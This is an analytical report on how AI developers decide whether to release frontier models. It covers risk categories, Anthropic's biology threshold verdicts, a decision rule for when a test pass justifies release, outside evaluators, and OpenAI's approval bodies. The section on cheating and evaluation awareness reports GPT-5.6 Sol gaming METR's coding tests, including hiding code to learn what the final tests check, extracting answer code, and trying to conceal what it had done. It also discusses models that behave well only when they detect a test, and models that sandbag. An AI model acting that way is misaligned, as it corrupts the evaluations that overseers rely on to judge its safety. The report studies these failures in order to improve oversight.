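Companies have also borrowed from one another. GovAI notes that Anthropic was the first to publish a document of this kind, in 2023, and OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Lawmakers then wrote similar categories into rules, and OpenAI wrote a framework to match those rules. The eight lists are therefore much weaker evidence that these risks matter most than eight independent judgments would be.

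Developers have a reasonable defence of short lists. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, and Anthropic wants to limit its policy to the catastrophic risks it ranks highest and cover everything else in other documents. Testing capacity is also scarce, so a framework with thirty risk categories might lead to careless tests in all of them. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six after finding that teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

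This justifies having few dimensions, but not choosing them by the size of the worst single event. If a product has 500 million users, a modest harm to one user in a thousand affects 500,000 people. Testers can also measure some of these harms more easily than they can measure help with a weapon, because they can safely run the real task.

### Categories that companies added or dropped

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate a model in each category before and after safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

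In April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already reached medium in that category, so a rating one level higher would have blocked a release under the old rule. The timing raises suspicion but does not establish a motive. Fortune found safety experts divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voicing concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks and warned that the company's own list of changes was incomplete.

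OpenAI's later explanation is that manipulation is often easier to deal with once a model is in use than in tests before release. This is reasonable for organised campaigns, because an influence operation consists mostly of ordinary messages and is recognisable by the pattern across hundreds of accounts, which testers can't see before launch. But testers can measure how much a conversation with the model changes people's opinions, and it is useful to know whether a model is unusually persuasive before millions of people talk to it. Monitoring also begins only after people have started using the model.

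Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result. This is narrower than persuasion in general, and would exclude a model that only helped sell more products. The EU Code also lists harmful manipulation, and because of this OpenAI covered the subject again in May 2026, in a framework written partly to satisfy the code, but set no threshold for it.

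Anthropic has changed its list of risks several times. Until October 2024, reaching the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic then decided that the level it had first chosen did not justify the stricter standard, so reaching it triggered only further evaluation and faster preparation. The same revision added a threshold for AI research.

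In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, although its policy did not yet require one. The complete rewrite of the policy came two weeks later.

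Companies tend to revise a threshold as their models approach it, and the revision can tighten or loosen it. Outsiders need the old text to tell which has happened. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online and, for most revisions, publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may bring a larger change. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) outlines the new direction, a broader approach that covers monitoring, alignment and security during both training and deployment. If OpenAI carries this out, a model's propensities alone could block a release, and loss of control would move from "tracked" to "block" in the first row of the table.

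### Microsoft's review of uses

Microsoft reviews both models and their uses. From 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint board that examined the most capable models before release. Microsoft (2023) describes a further review of its own that examines how a model works inside a product, where engineers can add safeguards and measure their effect.

Before a limited preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant that used GPT-4, specialists attacked the system as a malicious user would. Other testers used it normally to find problems that could affect people with no bad intentions. Microsoft measured whether answers matched their sources, added links so users could check the answers, and limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift. None of these problems would have put GPT-4 over a threshold in the table.

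The company's Sensitive Uses process goes further and starts from the people a system might affect. Under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, staff must report a project if a foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example access to a job, a loan or housing;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

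A specialist team then examines the project and can recommend conditions. The imaginary sale to the hospitals would need a review because of the risk of injury to patients.

Microsoft's May 2024 transparency report counts more than 900 submissions since 2019, including nearly 300 in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 submissions concerned generative AI. These figures show that staff use the process, but not how often it ends in refusal rather than approval or conditions.

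In April 2019 Reuters reported that Microsoft had turned down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of everyone they stopped. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the system had learned mostly from pictures of white men, so it would wrongly flag women and people from minorities more often. Microsoft had to consider who would use the system and what a false match would mean for the person stopped, neither of which a test of the software's best performance would have shown.

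The process depends on staff foreseeing a use and reporting it. This is manageable when a police force asks for a particular product, but much harder when Microsoft rents out a general-purpose model through a cloud service.

### What most lists omit

Emotional reliance fits OpenAI's five criteria badly because it builds up over weeks of conversation, may be reversible, and harms people one at a time. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its routine safety tests for new models, but those tests are separate from the Preparedness Framework and its thresholds.

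Testers can measure discrimination by giving a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores, so measurement problems don't explain why the reviews leave it out. It fails other criteria for inclusion, since employers discriminated long before AI and each unfair decision does far less harm than an epidemic. The EU Code could still cover it, because developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they decide for themselves whether discrimination by their model is serious enough to count. Laws on hiring and credit cover more of it, though each applies only to a particular use.

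A capability threshold is the wrong tool for screening surveillance risks, because test scores can't distinguish a model useful for surveillance from one useful for ordinary work. A police state that wants to sort through intercepted messages needs a model that translates, summarises and searches well, and so does any large law firm.

Military use by an approved customer is missing for a related reason. The weapons scenarios involve terrorists, criminals and thieves, whom safeguards are supposed to keep out, while a defence ministry with a contract is an authorised user. Anthropic comes closest to covering such use. At its threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers show that no users, even those backed by a powerful state, become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. One of its officials also checks major contracts against its policy. But the harm from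 a contract to select targets for air strikes could fall well short of what Anthropic calls "catastrophic", and then none of the policy's thresholds would apply to the contract.

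## How test results become a decision, and how often they mislead

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it had to decide which of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons the model had reached. CB-1 covers helping novices with known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing leading specialists in developing new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

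### The biology verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic reached this verdict largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. It found that the two models differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the evidence about Mythos 5.1. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1, while the public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 gives the results of five automated tests.

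| Test | Threshold | Result that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | CB-1 | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades the checks of gene-synthesis companies | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
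| Predicting how well RNA sequences work, and designing better ones | CB-2 | Above three-quarters of 57 skilled people | Above on both parts |
| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Better |

Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on every test except the DNA one, which Anthropic plans to drop because it doubts the scores show whether a design would work in a living cell. Anthropic calls the two CB-2 tests necessary but insufficient, so the model may not be as close to CB-2 as its scores suggest. The tests last hours and have a clear answer, whereas a weapons programme takes much longer and its planners often can't tell whether they are on the right track.

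The verdict came from specialists who planned attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

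One exercise suggests the opposite. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the general teams, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. CB-2 is about replacing specialists, so this result deserves more weight than a fifth good benchmark score would. But the exercise covered only five teams, and plant-disease specialists are not among the few people in the world who could design a new weapon.

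Anthropic decided that four weaknesses outweighed the high scores. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It accepted poor plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored the stated limits on space and staff. People who knew the subject caught these errors more often than others did.

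Those are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist, but they are hard for anyone outside the company to check. They also come partly from a version with its refusals removed. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version, which would make the finished model look weaker than it is. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about its judgment on Mythos 5.1.

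The threshold had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks companies' documents, describes the older wording as focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy replaced this with the ability to substitute for a world-leading specialist throughout the process. Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card for an earlier model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that it assumes a lack of top specialists is the only obstacle that counts. The change does matter, because a model that made a competent team much faster could have met the old description but would not meet the new one unless it could also do a top specialist's job.

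Anthropic applied its usual CB-1 safeguards to Opus 5.5, along with the extra restrictions it had developed for Fable 5, which cover biology research with both peaceful and military uses. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that organisations with legitimate research can apply for access to the restricted capabilities through a verification programme. The extra restrictions limit the damage if the CB-2 verdict is wrong, but they would do nothing against a well-funded team that stole the model.

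### When a pass justifies release

Anthropic's cards describe risks as "low" or "low, but still not negligible". They don't give the probability that the verdict is wrong, or the highest probability of error that would be acceptable.

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. A false clearance is the approval of a system that is in fact dangerous, and a false alarm is a warning about a system that is in fact safe. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, given everything the reviewers know. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a dangerous system and *B* the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. Approval then has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Approval is the better choice when

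*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*) = *p\**

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 2 percent of systems are dangerous, that tests catch 90 percent of those, and that they wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. Releasing a dangerous system does 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, so *L* = 99*B* and *p\** = 1/100, or 1 percent. Out of 10,000 systems, the tests would produce these results:

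| Test result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 180/670 = 26.9% |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 20/9,330 = 0.2% |

Without a test, the reviewers should block every system, because a 2 percent chance of danger is above the 1 percent limit. The test lets them release the systems that pass. Most of the systems they block are safe, but blocking them is still correct, because a 26.9 percent chance of danger is far above the limit.

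Now suppose that the tests catch only half of the dangerous systems. The other 100 pass along with the 9,310 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 1.06 percent chance of being dangerous. That is too high for the reviewers to release a system on the strength of a pass. With the other numbers unchanged, the tests must catch about 53 percent of dangerous systems before a pass justifies release.

The rule also shows why people who accept the same test results can disagree about a release. Someone who thinks a dangerous release would be 999 times as bad as a wrongful block has a limit of 0.1 percent, so even the better test wouldn't justify release. The developer and its customers receive most of *B*. Much of *L* falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the limit too high.

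Reviewers can also approve a release with safeguards. Suppose, in the invented example, that safeguards prevent half of the harm from a dangerous system and, by blocking some legitimate work, remove a tenth of the benefit from a safe one. The limit rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 49.5), or about 1.8 percent. The developer could then release a system that passed the weaker test, as long as the safeguards were on. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to treat its models as CB-1 without proving that they are. If the models are not CB-1, some biologists lose access to some answers, which is a much smaller loss than cancelling the release.

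*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5's classifiers block by about 85 percent, because so many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model still refuses some work in virology and toxicology. Using classifiers involves the same trade-off that reviewers face between blocking harmless uses and allowing harmful ones, but it applies to each request.

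The example depends on the share of dangerous systems that the tests catch. Nobody can measure that share directly for biological weapons, because doing so would require a set of models already known to be capable of helping with such a weapon. (The rule also covers only the harm that the tests look for, so a pass is no evidence about other harms.) Researchers do have evidence of particular ways in which tests go wrong.

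### Cheating and evaluation awareness

Small choices in how testers run a benchmark can change the results. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these differences too small to mean anything, and it is probably right, because both models scored far above the experts' average.

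Cheating caused a much larger discrepancy in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses a model's skill as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check, and in another it extracted source code that contained the answer.

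| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as robust. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for judging whether a customer can rely on the model's work. It makes less sense for deciding whether the model is safe to release, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown considerable skill and might have been able to solve the task honestly. Reviewers worried about wrongly clearing a model should not rely on the lowest figure merely because it comes from the standard method.

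METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and detecting such jumps is one of the main reasons to test a model.

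Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. A model may notice a test and act no differently, so these figures do not show how often the model faked its results.

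If a fifth of the dangerous systems in the invented example recognised the test and hid the problem, the tests would catch 72 percent of dangerous systems instead of 90. A system that passed would then have a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, which is still low enough for release under the release rule. If more than about 41 percent of the dangerous systems hid the problem, a pass would no longer be enough.

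Researchers find evaluation awareness most easily when a model mentions it in its written reasoning, so their counts may be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The same problem affects the search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model read 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and look for signs of sandbagging or refusal. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi writes that Anthropic assumed a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it, and argues that this assumption could fail just when the danger becomes serious.

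Sandbagging also matters for the biology verdict, because the judgment on Mythos 5.1 depends on its plans having been disappointing. A plan can be disappointing because the model couldn't come up with a new design or because it withheld one. Anthropic's monitoring of the model inside the company found no sandbagging, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would detect it.

METR thinks that OpenAI would probably detect worse misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because the model cheated openly and OpenAI found and reported incidents in which it tried to conceal what it had done. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, but it means that no test result would settle whether a model is safe. Good behaviour could mean that the model is safe or that it hides its misbehaviour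 well, and METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A high score on virology questions worries reviewers because they expect the model to help a person do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation with real people and equipment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

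The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to order. They tried to make a harmless kind of virus that doctors use in gene therapy.

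Only four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate (95 percent confidence interval).

Other results favour the models slightly. When asked to keep human cells alive, 68.8 percent of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with language models also finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that language models make success about 1.4 times as likely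 on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The transcripts help explain why models with strong benchmark scores helped so little. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people with language models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

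Mythos 5.1's score on the virology questions, more than twice the experts' average, therefore does not mean that a novice using it has twice an expert's skill. Hong and colleagues say this benchmark measures knowledge and short tasks rather than hands-on skill. A developer that relied on it alone would probably raise false alarms about CB-1.

The trial does not rule out risk from the models of 2026, which are much more capable than those the participants used. It is also weak evidence about a patient team with more than eight weeks, and almost no evidence about CB-2, where the user is already an expert who would notice a wrong sequence. Even a 1.4-fold increase could matter if many people tried. The trial is most useful to reviewers for its method, which measured whether people succeeded. That is much closer to the harm than a score on questions. But the trial took eight weeks of laboratory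 work, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. A developer could run such a trial every year or so to check its benchmarks, but not for every release.

### Outside evaluators

Much of the evidence needs interpretation, so it matters who interprets it. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the 11-hour estimate to the 270-hour one, or to give more weight to the model's weak ideas than to the general microbiologists who matched specialists. It may do this honestly. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of automated research no longer distinguish between models, so the company is "going on vibes". Outside evaluators have no sales to lose from a delay, and they can use tests the developer did not design.

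Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. Frontier Design had also run the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the two CB-2 tests in the table. Outsiders therefore produced much of the biology evidence, but Anthropic set the thresholds for a notable result and drew the conclusion.

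METR (2026) looked only at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, used five tasks and received no payment. It wrote the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's card describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion on automated research. That is not an independent ruling, because METR says it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR also says it did not assess the model's alignment.

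OpenAI gave METR more access for GPT-5.6 Sol, including to a version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw written reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR says the staff checked for confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. OpenAI could still have legally prevented METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

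METR defends such arrangements because a company will share more if it can control what becomes public. Accepting that control in exchange for access is reasonable while outside testing is new, but the public can't tell whether an evaluator found no problems or was not free to publish them. Government testers can have different powers and their own secret material, such as the classified benchmark for cyber skill in the United States. METR warns that its work on GPT-5.6 Sol was not formal oversight that the public can rely on.

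## Approval bodies inside AI companies

After outside evaluators and a company's own testers finish, someone inside the company decides whether to release the system. At OpenAI, the decision passes from an internal Safety Advisory Group to the company's leadership, and then to a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's approval process comes from a trial in spring 2026, in which co-founder Elon Musk accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting profit ahead of its charitable mission. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified about how OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff divide their work (Lopatto and Field, 2026). One team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, another handles the Preparedness Framework, and others train models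 to follow human values, write the specification for model behaviour or carry out investigations.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Leadership can reject the group's advice. For example, if the group concludes that a new model has High capability in cybersecurity and that its safeguards are too weak, leadership could still schedule the release. The board's Safety and Security Committee could then hold the model back, but only if somebody told it that the group had objected.

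No single public document describes OpenAI's whole approval process. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework came out six months before the restructuring that set out the committee's present powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two non-profit groups that monitor the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not updated the framework to include those powers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce with penalties under SB 53, does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities as the Preparedness Framework. If leadership bypassed its advisers, it would therefore violate the Preparedness Framework but not necessarily the Frontier Governance Framework.

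### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included four directors, one of whom was Sam Altman, whose decisions the committee would be examining. The other members were five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security.

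Altman left the committee that September, after it had spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

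In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. To get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow this, it made 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain examines one by one. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, which appoints these directors and can remove them, has a safety and security committee. The committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions in this area and can demand measures up to and including halting a release.

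Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The confirmation still matters because OpenAI itself gave the committee those powers in 2024 and could have quietly removed them, but has now made written promises to two attorneys general.

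In the same interview, Kolter also took a broad view of what the committee covers, listing the effect of chatbots on people's mental health as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. On that view, the committee could stop a release over a harm for which OpenAI's frameworks have no threshold. OpenAI has not published the contract or said how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would accept such an order.

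In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026 he testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay", and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He added that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical of OpenAI, counts this as compliance with the promise that the committee may halt releases.

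The testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but much weaker evidence that it is strict, because the public doesn't know which models it delayed, why, or for how long. A delay could have been a month to add safeguards or a weekend to finish paperwork. The lack of resistance from managers could mean that they respect the committee, or that it asked only for things they were willing to give.

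In September 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board (*Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models, but he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI, so the government loses an experienced evaluator.

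Christiano is unusually worried about losing control of AI for a board member of an AI company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He says these numbers are meant to communicate his beliefs and are not the output of a model. He also writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. A company that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen him, although one member cannot necessarily stop a release alone.

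### Decisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers leave the decision closer to management. The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with the procedures that three competitors set out in 2025. Those procedures may have changed since, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Company | Who decides | Who can override | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Frameworks and system cards; the committee's proceedings are confidential |
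| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate committee; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision before it takes effect | The policy and its earlier versions, system cards, risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body that judges the safety case | No separate body named | The framework, model cards, reports on tests for some models |
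| Meta | A leadership team, after reviews by research and product staff | No separate body named | The framework, model cards, research papers |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its scaling policy. Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in Anthropic but can choose most of its directors. They do not vote on releases, so they influence them indirectly, through their power to change who runs the company. They hear of a decision before it takes effect and can object, but the release does not need their consent.

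Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than the others. Its system cards show, for example, that it was somewhat uncertain about the biology verdict on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has the stronger formal check but keeps that check's work secret. It is hard to say which arrangement is safer. Publication lets outsiders find a bad argument, though usually after the model is on sale. A committee can act before the release but may accept a bad argument that no outsider ever sees.

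### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI's earlier experience shows how a formal check can fail. From 2021 it shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft. Microsoft said in October 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or later deployment. Staff of both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including, where appropriate, through attacks by testers and evaluations by outsiders. The review also included a search for previously unknown capabilities in the model.

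GPT-4 went through this process, but in 2022, before the board had cleared it, Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their findings, including that OpenAI had advised against the test. A Microsoft spokesman had earlier told the *New York Times* that the tests did not involve GPT-4. The company did not confirm that they did until after the *New Yorker* article appeared.

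OpenAI's directors found out almost by accident. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting, and afterward somebody informally told one of the directors, Tasha McCauley. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the magazine that the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

The Deployment Safety Board had a trigger, a list of required evidence and the formal backing of both companies. Its weakness was that Microsoft already had the model and could run the test without anything further from the board. If one partner can deploy a model alone, a joint veto depends on that partner's willingness to wait. Engineers can reduce this dependence by restricting access to the model. OpenAI's Control Room, for instance, cuts off a research job's access to a model if the job lacks approval. A joint board could similarly have kept the model unavailable to Bing until the reviewers released it.

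Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified at the trial about the Deployment Safety Board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model that bypassed review posed a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because the company needed processes that people reliably followed before its models became more powerful. A full review of a low-risk test may waste time. That is a good reason to have a quick procedure for small tests, but not to let the team that wants to run a test decide that it doesn't need a review.

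### The disputed approvals

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, gives one account. Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

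According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous sources detail Sam Altman’s alleged untrustworthiness in new report*, the *New Yorker* reported that Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, and that this proved to be a misrepresentation when a director asked for the documents. In Hagey's account, the dispute concerned two features of a model, but Gizmodo's wording suggests that the model itself lacked approval. Microsoft's statement that the joint board reviewed GPT-4 fits better with Hagey's account, though it doesn't give the review's date or result.

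Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, alleged in memos that Altman had played down the need for safety approval in a later conversation with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and had cited the company's top lawyer. When Murati checked, the lawyer replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". At the trial, Musk's lawyer made what appears to be the same accusation, claiming that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert on nonprofits answered that no board could accept such conduct, but he had been told to assume that the alleged facts were true.

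These accounts come partly from people with reasons to think badly of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the investigation draws on memos compiled by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later founded competing companies. Toner and McCauley were directors when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and lost their seats after he returned within days. The jury in Musk's case sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what the joint board had approved.

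Toner has made the general complaint more than once. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". McCauley testified that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence" that it was informed, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. The two directors' accounts are consistent with each other and with Hagey's, and a false claim about an approval is easy to check against paperwork, so the charge is fairly credible. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the joint board's decisions on GPT-4.

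The directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what a safety body had decided about his own product. Even an honest chief executive might confuse an approval in principle with a signed one. The dispute could hardly have arisen if the directors had received the body's decisions directly.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, a level for which it had no detailed release standard. The Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a future update, which OpenAI was supposed to write before any model reached that level. It had promised an update on 18 August but had not finished it. OpenAI took precautions for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights and additional monitoring. Not For Private Gain argues that the company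 was improvising these measures when it should have written a standard beforehand and followed it.

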